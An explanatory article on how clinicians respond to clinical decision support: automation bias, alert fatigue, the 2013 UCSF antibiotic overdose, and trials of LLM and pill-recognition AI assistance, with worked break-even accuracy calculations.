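# AI-enabled clinical decision support: how clinicians respond to its recommendations, and how to test that the combination is safe

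## Decision support and the ways clinicians respond to it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. A doctor ordering an antibiotic may see a warning about the patient's allergy, a ward nurse may see an estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate overnight, and a family doctor may read a list of possible diagnoses that a chatbot has written from the notes. The software is mainly meant to prevent errors, and it does prevent some, but it also changes the clinician's work. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, distinguishes tools that sharpen a person's own perception, such as a monitor that plots vital signs as a line, from tools that take over part of the task and leave the person to watch and judge the output. The safety of the second kind depends on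 how well people judge that output.

### What the clinician sees

A rule-based alert is a warning that appears when a patient's record meets a written condition. For example, a rule may show a message when a doctor orders a certain drug for a patient whose kidney function is below a certain value. The rules often come from a company that sells drug information. In the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, counted 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders between August 2019 and June 2020, or about one for every ten orders. Some hospitals use active alerts, which block the order until the doctor clicks a button or gives a reason. The Seoul alerts were passive lines of text beside the order, which a doctor could ignore without taking any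 action. Anyone can read a rule and see why the warning appeared. But a rule takes into account only the facts written into it, and a particular patient usually has others.

A predictive score is a number, usually the probability of an event such as death or readmission, that a statistical model calculates from many entries in a patient's record. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients. The hospital may then choose a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more true cases but causes more false alarms. A doctor who sees "18%" beside a patient's name cannot tell from that patient whether the number is accurate, because 18% is compatible with the patient either deteriorating or not. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot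 judge a model's calibration, meaning how well its probabilities match what happens across a population.

A large language model (LLM), such as the models behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on text and generates text. It gives the clinician prose, such as a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons, a summary of a hospital stay, or a comment on a treatment plan. Prose can be wrong in more ways than an alert can. It may contain an invented fact, omit a true one, or present a persuasive argument for the wrong conclusion. It probably also takes more work to check. Sánchez contrasts a flagged spot on an image, which the reader can inspect in a moment, with a written diagnosis, which takes much the same reasoning to check as diagnosing the patient from scratch. The review offers this as a hypothesis about why LLMs have helped doctors less than image software has, but none of the trials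 it covers tested it.

### Four combinations of advice and response

Advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or not. Four invented patients show the possible results.

- **Right advice, followed.** Mr A once stopped breathing after a dose of penicillin. His doctor orders amoxicillin, which belongs to the same family, sees the allergy warning and picks an unrelated antibiotic.
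- **Right advice, not followed.** Mrs B's kidneys have begun to fail since her admission, and a warning recommends a lower dose of her blood thinner. Her doctor has closed a dozen pointless dose warnings since breakfast and closes this one too. She bleeds.
- **Wrong advice, followed.** Ms C is breathless after a long flight. A chatbot's text makes a fluent case for pneumonia, and her doctor prescribes antibiotics and never looks for the clot in her lung.
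- **Wrong advice, not followed.** Mr D weighs 70 kilograms, but someone typed 7 into his record, so an ordinary dose of painkiller sets off an overdose warning. His doctor spots the typing error and gives the dose.

An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss or depart from a recommendation, rightly or wrongly, so Mrs B's doctor and Mr D's doctor both made one. Ms C's doctor made a commission error, which is doing something wrong because the software advised it. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no prompt. This would happen if the rule for Mrs B's drug were missing from the database and a doctor who had come to expect warnings saw none and signed the order without looking at her blood results. If the absence of a warning counts as advice that all is well, that doctor, like Ms C's, followed wrong advice from the software.

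Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence for it warrants, can produce both kinds of error. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention to alerts after many have been irrelevant or wrong, explains what happened to Mrs B. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians ignore true warnings as well as false ones. The same prescriber can have both automation bias and alert fatigue, closing every alert unread and still taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the order is safe. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as the doctors of Mr A and Mr D did.

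### Why override and acceptance rates mislead

Researchers have counted overrides for decades because computers log them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Even the highest rate is not evidence of recklessness, because an override rate has no bearing on safety until someone has judged the alerts themselves. In the Seoul study, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts and judged whether each alert, and the doctor's response to it, suited the patient.

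| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert right for the patient | 13 | 15 |
| Alert wrong for the patient | 8 | 340 |

In another six cases the reviewers could not judge the response. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers approved of 92.4% of all responses. But when the alert was right (top row), doctors followed it 13 times and overrode it 15 times. The overall approval rate hides this because wrong alerts outnumbered right ones by more than twelve to one.

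Park and colleagues sampled from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, so these counts do not describe every alert in the department. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal before they settled on a joint verdict. Their kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.47 on the alerts and only 0.28 on the responses. Computer logs can overstate how often doctors accept alerts. In the log, doctors appeared to have changed the order in 182 of the 382 cases, but many had entered the same order again within 48 hours. By subtraction, at least 155 of those 182 apparent acceptances were overrides.

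Clinicians who override a smaller share of alerts can still make much worse decisions. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined kidney-related drug alerts. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, well below the rate in Seoul, but reviewers found only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate.

Acceptance rates don't measure how well clinicians tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. The first accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The second accepts 80 of the right ones and all 10 wrong ones, and rejects the other 10 right ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but the first has made no errors and the second has made 20.

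### From aviation to medicine

Research on automation bias began in aviation in the 1990s, when psychologists working with NASA asked whether automated aids, which airlines had adopted to reduce human error, might cause new kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half had an aid that announced the events, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

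Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. The aid helped on most events but also created errors that rarely occurred without it.

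In a follow-up experiment, neither a second crew member nor an instruction to verify every directive reduced the errors. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training cannot prevent it.

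Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) combined this research with research from medicine in *Automation bias*, screening 13,821 papers from several fields and keeping 74. They found that trust in the tool, self-confidence, workload and time pressure affected how much people relied on it. They list training among the things that may reduce the bias, which is consistent with the cockpit result if training can reduce the bias without preventing it. Goddard (2012) gives the figures in a doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. Across four controlled healthcare studies, people with wrong advice made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases, and people without it in 172 of 407. The pooled risk of a wrong decision was 26% higher with wrong advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

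In the thesis, Goddard prefers to measure the share of cases in which a clinician had the correct answer, consulted the software and changed to an incorrect one. This excludes cases in which the clinician followed wrong advice but already held the same wrong view. The share was 6% to 11% in four studies. In the study with the 6% share, clinicians also changed from wrong to right in 12% of cases, so the software did more good than harm. Goddard adds that few of the healthcare studies stated how accurate their software was, which makes the rates hard to apply to other tools.

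### The tool's accuracy and the clinician's accuracy

A manufacturer can report that its software is right 90% of the time. The patient gets the decision of a person who has seen the software's advice, and how often that decision is right depends on three quantities:

accuracy of clinician with tool = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of cases in which the advice is right, a is how often the clinician decides correctly when the advice is right, and b is how often the clinician decides correctly when the advice is wrong.

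Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, supply values for a and b. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe for invented patients, each with one dangerous drug on the list. Without software, the students caught the dangerous drug 51% of the time. With a correct alert, they caught it 92% of the time. When the software missed the dangerous drug and flagged a harmless one, they caught it only 22% of the time, even though the experimenters had told them to double-check. With these values in the formula, students using a tool that is right in 90% of cases would catch about 85% of dangerous drugs, which is much better than they did alone but worse than the tool's own 90%. The tool's break-even accuracy is the value of p at which help and harm cancel.

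In this formula, b may change when p improves. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when they are near the end of a shift. A more accurate tool gives fewer wrong recommendations, but its users may catch a smaller share of them.

Clinicians can also fail to make use of a tool that performs better than they do. Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written patient cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The investigators suggested that the doctors may have prompted poorly, held on to first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but measured none of these.

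Each term in the formula needs its own measurement. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs the tool on live patient data but hides the output from clinicians, measures p but not a or b. Because a good tool seldom gives wrong advice, experimenters measure b by inserting seeded errors, which are pieces of wrong advice placed deliberately to see whether users catch them. The clinician's unaided accuracy is the baseline for judging any benefit, but it can fall after the clinician has worked with a tool, an effect called deskilling. Only measurements repeated over months would show that decline.

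### Verification, validation and care transitions

Engineers use verification to check whether a product meets its written design requirements. For example, one requirement might be that a warning appears before a doctor can sign an order for metformin if the patient's kidney filtration is below 30 millilitres a minute. A tester can check this with made-up patient records and no clinician. Engineers use validation to check whether the product meets its users' needs and intended use under realistic conditions. Here, a requirement might be that doctors on an ordinary shift choose a safe dose more often with the tool than without it, counting the cases in which the warning is wrong or missing. Testing this requires doctors, interruptions and some bad advice from the tool. Nystrom criticises manufacturers for simulating mostly ordinary situations in which their product looks effective, and wants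 simulations that show when, how and where it could fail.

Software can pass verification and still not fit how clinicians work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts doctors to check the list of a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital. The alert appears whenever nobody has checked the list, as its rule requires. But pharmacists and doctors share that job, and a doctor who opens the list too early gets the alert before the pharmacists have finished their part.

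Admission is one example of a care transition, in which a patient moves between wards, institutions, or hospital and home, and information and responsibility pass to someone else. Information gets lost at these points partly because the two sides often keep separate records. The clinician who knows the patient also condenses days of observation into a page, usually in a hurry, and leaves out what seems obvious, and the recipient cannot see what is missing. Test results arrive after the doctor who ordered them has handed over, and each side may assume that the other will act on them.

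Decision support mostly works from the record, so it is affected by these gaps. Suppose a surgeon stops a patient's blood thinner before an operation and the discharge letter omits the date for restarting it. The family doctor's list still shows the drug as current. Software that reads this list will warn about interactions with a drug the patient no longer takes, but not about the clot risk of going without it.

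## Medication alerts and the 2013 antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013 a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, although its software had shown staff warnings about the dose. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the error in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*. All of the software involved was rule-based. It compared doses with limits and barcodes with orders, without machine learning.

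The boy, Pablo Garcia, has a rare genetic disease called NEMO syndrome, which causes frequent infections. According to *The Error*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, he entered the hospital on the morning of 26 July for a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. That evening he should have taken one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic.

### How one tablet became 38½

Doctors often base children's doses on body weight, so the ordering screen accepted either a total in milligrams (mg) or milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg). *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) traces the error to this choice of units. The resident, a doctor in specialist training, had first ordered the drug by weight. A pharmacist then asked her to change the dose to 160 mg. She typed 160, meaning the whole dose, but the screen kept the last unit the doctor had used, so the order became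 160 mg for every kilogram of the boy's weight.

If one tablet supplies 160 mg, 38½ tablets supply 6,160 mg, which is what a mistaken order for 160 mg per kilogram would give a boy of about 38½ kilograms. When someone enters a total dose as a dose per kilogram, the intended dose is multiplied by the patient's weight in kilograms. The same mistake would give a 10-kilogram child ten times the intended dose, and that amount would look less strange to the nurse.

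### The warnings, the robot and the barcode

The software showed the resident an overdose warning. She had taken the required ten hours of computer training and had used the same record system as a student, but *The Doctor*, another chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, says the alerts constantly annoyed her. Even an order for Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child triggered one. Colleagues had advised her to ignore the alerts, according to *Alert Fatigue*, a primer on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. She closed the warning. She had typed the same number the pharmacist had given her, which probably made the warning look like another false alarm.

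The order went back to the pharmacy for approval. It contained the number the pharmacist had asked for, 160, and a doctor had just signed it. The pharmacist dismissed a warning too. *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016), which is based partly on a talk by Wachter, reports that every physician, pharmacist and nurse involved trusted the record and carried out the order as it stood there, although the software flagged the dose each time.

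A robot then filled the order, so nobody in the pharmacy counted out the 38½ tablets for a single dose. Counting them by hand would have given someone another chance to question the dose.

The tablets reached Brooke Levitt, a nurse on the ward. *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (GBH, 2016) reports that the dose, which it rounds to 39 tablets, seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen showed 39 tablets as the intended dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then unwrapped the tablets and gave them to him. Salber adds that Levitt was covering an unfamiliar ward, and that Pablo's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. He swallowed them all. He later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over,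 and then had a grand mal seizure, a convulsion of the whole body. He recovered.

A barcode check compares the tablet in the nurse's hand with the order in the computer. It catches the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but if the order is wrong, the check will confirm the wrong dose. Levitt wondered whether any boy should take 39 of these tablets, and the scan settled her doubt even though it could not check whether the dose was safe.

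Successive checks protect a patient only to the extent that each person judges the dose independently. Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one dosing error in ten. If they judge independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three, but if the pharmacist and the nurse accept whatever the doctor has signed, one in ten does. In San Francisco, the resident relied on the pharmacist's number, the pharmacist relied on the resident's signature, and the nurse relied on an order that both of them had approved.

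The case also contains two opposite mistakes. The resident and the pharmacist dismissed correct warnings, as happens with alert fatigue. The nurse made a commission error by giving the tablets partly because the software had confirmed the dose. Advice to trust the computer more might have helped at the first two steps but would have made the last one worse. Earlier that year, *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013), a teaching case about a toddler, had already discussed how electronic ordering can make staff complacent, in the context of weight-based dosing.

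The same pattern occurred at another hospital. PSQH's *Case study* reports a fatal incident at DeKalb Medical in which a doctor ordered 100 mg of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug that adults usually take in doses of 5 or 10 mg. The doctor had not questioned an error that another physician had left in the patient's file. The pharmacist who reviewed the order also missed the error, although the software had shown an alert. The pharmacy director told inspectors that pharmacists may override such alerts by mistake because they receive so many false ones.

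In the UCSF interview *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter says that patients are far safer with computers than without them, even though the system partly caused this error. He criticizes the testing. At Boeing he met engineers who would not release a cockpit until pilots had spent thousands of hours trying it while the engineers watched from behind them. A screen that keeps the last unit can pass verification because it works as its designers intended. Watching a few tired residents correct an order on it might have exposed the problem.

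### How many overrides are right

The advice to ignore the alerts was wrong for Pablo's order, though fairly good for most others. Poly and colleagues found that clinicians override between about half and nearly all medication alerts. Whether they are right to do so depends largely on the kind of alert. Reviewers judged 96% of overrides appropriate in the Seoul emergency department, but only 29% of overrides of kidney-related drug alerts. A single hospital-wide rate of appropriate overrides would therefore combine alerts that should be removed with others that need much more attention.

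Prescribers can't rely on habit when they respond to dose alerts in children. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* describes a child with a kidney disorder who kept losing potassium in the urine. A specialist team prescribed potassium to replace it, and the software produced a high-severity alert because the daily dose and frequency exceeded the standard limits. The prescription was nonetheless right for the child. Pablo's order also exceeded the limits, but it was an overdose. To tell the two cases apart, a doctor has to read the alert and think about the patient, and a doctor with a screen full of Tylenol warnings is unlikely to take the time.

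In a project summarised by AHRQ PSNet, investigators reviewed all antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts. They found that overrides were associated with dosing errors, and that in many cases the patient received an overdose and had symptoms.

### What alerts changed in an Italian hospital

Override rates show how doctors respond to alerts, but not what they would have done without them. Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations*, measured that directly in a trial at Vimercate Hospital in northern Italy. The trial included all 6,480 patients on the internal medicine wards from November 2015 to December 2016. A commercial system checked every patient's record against 262 rules, which covered matters such as drug interactions, doses for patients with failing kidneys, and overdue blood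 tests. Doctors saw the resulting reminders on screen for a random half of the patients. For the other half, the software logged the reminders but hid them.

The investigators counted a reminder as resolved if doctors dealt with the problem that triggered it. Doctors resolved 38.0% of the 14,403 reminders they could see. They also resolved 33.7% of the 13,991 they could not see, because they had noticed the problem themselves or had changed the treatment for some other reason. The trial's headline result, a change in practice in about 4 of 100 patients, comes from this difference, though the figure is actually per 100 reminders. Doctors had to see about 23 reminders for one extra problem to be resolved.

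The trial detected no improvement in patient outcomes. In the reminder group, 5.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 6.2% of the others, a difference well within chance. The median stay was eight days in both groups. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths, and most of the reminders concerned care that has little influence on survival but may still be good medicine, such as preventing constipation in patients starting a strong opioid.

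The figure of 4 in 100 may be too low. The same doctors treated patients in both groups, so a reminder about one patient may have improved the care of another whose reminders were hidden. The reminders also didn't interrupt anyone, and Moja and colleagues note that interruptive alerts usually have more effect. But they also attribute the low response to the volume of inconsequential messages, which the software couldn't filter well. The hospital had accepted the publisher's rules without working out which ones suited its wards. The effect did not fade over the 14 months, so the low response can't be explained by doctors growing tired of the reminders during the trial.

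### Filtering alerts with machine learning

If most alerts are useless, an obvious remedy is to show fewer of them. Moja and colleagues suggest selecting alerts by their perceived relevance. A machine-learning filter can do this by scoring each alert before it appears and hiding those with low scores. Developers can train the filter on a hospital's log of past alerts, so that it gives low scores to alerts like those doctors usually dismissed.

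But the log records what doctors did, and doctors are sometimes wrong. A filter trained on the Seoul doctors' responses would learn to classify more than half of the correct alerts as noise. Clinicians could judge the alerts from patients' charts instead, but this is slow, and reviewers often disagree, as they did in Seoul.

Whether doctors accept an alert is also a poor guide to whether it is useful. In the Vimercate trial, doctors resolved a third of the problems whose reminders were hidden from them. A filter that keeps the alerts doctors tend to act on would therefore keep many that make no difference. A better filter would keep the kinds of alert that doctors resolve more often when they see them, which developers can look for by hiding some alerts at random, as this trial did.

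Few logs contain a 38-fold overdose. Doctors routinely dismiss dose warnings for children, so a filter that considers only the type of alert may hide the one for Pablo. If it also considers how far the dose exceeds the limit, it could put his warning at the top of the list. A hospital can also catch such overdoses without machine learning, by setting a ceiling for each drug that no plausible patient would need to exceed and blocking any order above it until someone has rechecked the order.

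A filter's mistakes are also harder to notice than a doctor's. When a doctor wrongly overrides an alert, the log records both the alert and the response, so someone can review them later. But the doctor sees no warning if the filter hides a correct alert, which makes an omission error more likely. A hospital using a filter would have to keep logging the hidden alerts and pay clinicians to check a sample of them.

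Hospitals have trimmed their alerts without such a model. The investigators in the antibiotic project used their findings to refine the hospital's alerts and remove some useless ones. Neither they nor Moja and colleagues tested a learned filter with clinicians in live care. A test on stored logs can estimate how many alerts a filter would hide and how many of those were correct, but not whether doctors would read the remaining alerts more carefully, which is the main reason for wanting a filter. They may not, particularly where sepsis scores and other predictions add warnings to the same screen.

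### Language models that look for prescribing errors

The other remedy is to replace the rules with an LLM, which can read the clinical notes along with the prescription. In principle, it could detect that a child loses potassium and not flag that prescription. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested this idea in Singapore. They wrote 40 vignettes, or patient cases used in place of real patients, and put 91 prescribing errors into them. The cases covered 16 specialties and were hard, with a median of 13 medication orders each. A panel of senior pharmacists and doctors agreed on the correct answers.

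Six pharmacists from two hospitals reviewed some cases alone and others with written comments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 LLM that newer models have since overtaken. They had 90 minutes for seven or eight cases. To count as correct, an answer had to identify the drug and the problem, propose an acceptable action and pose no significant risk to the patient. The model alone found 51% of the errors in the validation stage, pharmacists alone found 46%, and pharmacists with the model found 61%. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52% and pharmacists with the model found 66%.

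These figures look promising, but the differences in overall accuracy between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). If the arrangements were equally good, chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than a third of the time. Six pharmacists are too few to show that the model improves their work, although Ong and colleagues write as if it does.

The pharmacists did worse with the model's help at finding inappropriate doses, catching 43% of them compared with 52% alone. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and institutions, and that the model's training data was not restricted to curated or current drug guidance. The pharmacists may have followed wrong comments about doses, or they may have stopped looking when the model made no comment. We can't tell which from the published results, because they don't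 list the pharmacists' accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. The drop could also be due to chance. Still, this is the kind of error that harmed Pablo, and a hospital that used the overall 61% to justify replacing its dose alerts would be taking a risk.

An LLM can also produce too many warnings, as rules can. *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 61 errors, compared two designs that let a model look up drug information. The more elaborate design found 43% of the errors, compared with 35% for the simpler one, but 32% of its warnings were correct, compared with 41%. The team chose the simpler design to limit false alarms. In the later study, 57% of the problems that pharmacists reported with the model were real, compared with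 52% for pharmacists alone, so the extra detections did not come with a larger share of false alarms.

It is hard to judge from these cases what the model may miss. The researchers adapted them from errors that pharmacists had already caught and reported, so the test contains few of the errors that pharmacists tend to overlook, where a second check would be most useful. The study also did not compare the model with rule-based alerts. Ong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 68 trials in which rule-based support improved prescribing behaviour by 4.4%, close to the Vimercate result, but that figure is not comparable to a score on invented cases.

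Neither version of the Singapore study used the tool on real patients. The pharmacists knew they were taking part in a test, and they had a fixed period for the task without wards phoning them for medicines. Clinicians used LLM alerts in live care in the Kenyan trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, where they fully followed the advice in 195 of 1,000 reviewed encounters with a red alert.

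## Pharmacists and doctors given right and wrong medication advice

Three teams reported participants' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, which the Singapore study did not do. A University of Michigan team studied pharmacists checking pills. One team at Imperial College London studied clinicians choosing between antibiotic drips and tablets, and another team there studied intensive-care doctors choosing doses.

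### Checking pills against a photograph

A pharmacist checks that each bottle of pills holds the prescribed drug before it leaves the pharmacy. The average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and dispensing errors occur in about 1.5% of prescriptions. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI that recognises pills in photographs would help with this check.

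Thirty US pharmacists each made 200 mock checks online. For each check, they compared a photograph of the filled bottle with a reference picture of the prescribed drug and accepted or rejected the bottle. They did one block of 100 checks without help and another with AI help, in random order. Fifteen pharmacists saw four boxes with the AI's verdict on whether the pill matched the prescription in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other fifteen saw the same boxes and a chart of the model's uncertainty.

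To estimate that uncertainty, the software runs each photograph through its neural network 50 times, switching off a random part of the network each time. The identification is fairly certain if the 50 answers agree and uncertain if they vary widely. The chart shows the resulting probabilities as a histogram.

Of the 100 checks with AI help, 76 showed the right drug and 24 showed a wrong one. The percentages below are the share of decisions that were correct, either accepting the right drug or rejecting the wrong one. The figures without AI repeat because those checks had no advice to group them by.

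| Drug in the bottle | AI advice | Checks out of 100 | No AI | Plain verdict | Verdict with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept (right advice) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject (wrong advice) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong | Reject (right advice) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept (wrong advice) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Both groups did worse than pharmacists without AI when the AI wrongly advised rejecting a correctly filled bottle, but much better when it correctly flagged a wrong drug.

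The bottom row shows the most dangerous case, in which the AI approves a wrong drug. Only two of the 100 checks were of this kind. With 15 pharmacists in each group, that gave 30 decisions per group, of which 25 (83.3%) were correct with the uncertainty display and 23 (76.7%) with the plain verdict. Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty display protected pharmacists from this kind of advice, but chance could easily produce a gap of two decisions, and all the decisions concern the same two photographs. At their usual rate, pharmacists without AI would have got about 24 of 30 right. The trial therefore can't show how often a pharmacist will hand over a wrong drug that the AI has approved.

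### What the uncertainty display changed

The third row, which covers 330 decisions per group, gives better evidence for the uncertainty display. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty caught 317 of these wrong drugs, and those who saw the plain verdict caught 303.

The following error totals combine all the rows and are calculated from the percentages. Each group checked 360 bottles that held the wrong drug and 1,140 that were filled correctly. The group with the plain verdict let 34 of the wrong bottles through and the group with the uncertainty display let 18 through, compared with about 68 at the rate of pharmacists without AI. The plain-verdict group needlessly rejected 52 of the correctly filled bottles and the uncertainty group rejected 86, compared with about 62 at the unaided rate.

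Overall accuracy was 94.2% with the plain verdict, 93.1% with the uncertainty display and 91.3% with no AI. This measure counts a needless second check and a wrong drug reaching a patient as one error each, so the plain verdict scored highest even though nearly twice as many wrong drugs got through with it as with the uncertainty display.

The uncertainty display is worth having if a pharmacy will accept the extra second checks needed to stop one more wrong drug. If 15 of every 1,000 filled bottles held the wrong drug, then at the error rates in the trial, the uncertainty display would cause about 29 more needless rejections than the plain verdict and stop, on average, about two-thirds of one more wrong drug. That is roughly 44 extra second checks for each additional wrong drug stopped. Many pharmacists would probably accept this, and Lester and colleagues prefer the uncertainty display for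 a similar reason. This ratio applies to an AI as unreliable as the one in the trial, and would change if the AI raised fewer false alarms.

Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists doubt the bottle, so they rejected more bottles whatever the AI advised. This fits the comparison with no AI, where the uncertainty group rejected more bottles in all four rows, but fits the comparison with the plain verdict less well. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a good bottle, the uncertainty group rejected it less often than the plain-verdict group. At least in those checks, the display seems to have helped pharmacists notice that the advice was weak.

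The uncertainty group was faster than the plain-verdict group, even though it received more information. When the AI correctly flagged a wrong drug, the uncertainty group took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for the plain-verdict group. When the AI wrongly flagged a right drug, the averages were 7.6 and 9.3 seconds. The plain verdict saved no time compared with working without AI in any of the four situations.

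However, the two groups contained different people. The plain-verdict group was older, with an average age of 43 compared with 36. Five of its 15 members had worked for more than 20 years, compared with one in the other group. Age could account for some of the difference in speed.

A companion paper, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, found that pharmacists also reported more trust in the AI when they saw its uncertainty. These pharmacists more often rejected bottles that the AI had approved, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for counting what people do.

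### The accuracy at which the AI starts to help

Suppose pharmacists shown the plain verdict check 1,000 correctly filled bottles, and the AI is right about 800 of them. The pharmacists accept 99.2% of those 800, or about 794, and 81.2% of the 200 that the AI wrongly flags, or about 162. That makes 956 correct decisions, a joint accuracy of 95.6%. This is the weighted average introduced earlier, p × a + (1 − p) × b, with p = 0.8, a = 0.992 and b = 0.812.

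The AI helps only if this average is higher than the accuracy of pharmacists working alone. Calling their unaided accuracy c and setting the two equal gives the break-even point:

p = (c − b) / (a − b)

For correctly filled bottles and the plain verdict, the AI must be right at least (94.6 − 81.2) / (99.2 − 81.2), or about 74%, of the time to avoid making pharmacists less accurate than they are without it. In the trial it was right on 60 of the 76 bottles, or 79%, so the benefit was small. An AI that was right 70% of the time would have lowered the pharmacists' accuracy from 94.6% to 93.8%.

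For bottles holding the wrong drug, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 30%. Pharmacists alone catch only 81.2% of wrong drugs, so there is much more room for help. The break-even estimate depends on the two photographs in the bottom row, so it could be far off.

The uncertainty display has no break-even point. When bottles were filled correctly, pharmacists using the display scored below their unaided level of 94.6% whether the advice was right or wrong, so a more accurate AI would not bring them above that level unless their own behaviour changed. When bottles contained the wrong drug, they scored above their unaided level of 81.2% in both cases.

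The break-even point depends on an accurate measurement of c, the unaided accuracy. Lester and colleagues used different sets of photographs for the checks with and without AI, so c is wrong if the set used without AI was slightly easier or harder than the other. If the true value of c were 93.6% instead of 94.6%, the break-even point would fall from 74% to 69%. A hospital or pharmacy that wants to use the formula should have the same people check the same kinds of case with and without the tool, and should calculate separate break-even points for errors with different consequences.

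### If the AI made fewer errors

In ordinary use, the pill model identifies 98.46% of photographs correctly. Lester and colleagues lowered this to 79% for the trial by choosing more of the photographs that the model had got wrong. At the model's normal accuracy, a pharmacist would have had to check more than 1,300 photographs to see as many misidentified ones as the trial included in 100. The model's advice was right in 82 of the 100 checks, three more than its identifications, because in three cases it misidentified a wrong pill as another wrong pill and still advised rejecting it.

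The choice makes it possible to measure b, but the value may not apply to a model that is nearly always right. Pharmacists who meet a false alarm every few minutes learn to check for themselves, but the earlier research on reliable automated systems suggests that someone who has seen 60 correct verdicts in a row may not.

In a follow-up by the Michigan team, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 pharmacists did the same task, again with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. After each check, the pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. Trust fell by an average of 15.8 points after a wrong verdict and rose by 3.0 points after a right one, so it took about five right verdicts to make up for one error. An AI with 79% accuracy makes its next error at about that point,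 while one with 98.5% accuracy makes it after about 65 right verdicts, which gives trust much longer to recover.

Kim and colleagues point out that a rare error may also stand out more, because nobody expects it. They didn't test either possibility. The pharmacists in their study received feedback after every check, which helps people notice how often an AI is wrong. A pharmacist at work may learn that a drug was wrong only if the patient brings it back.

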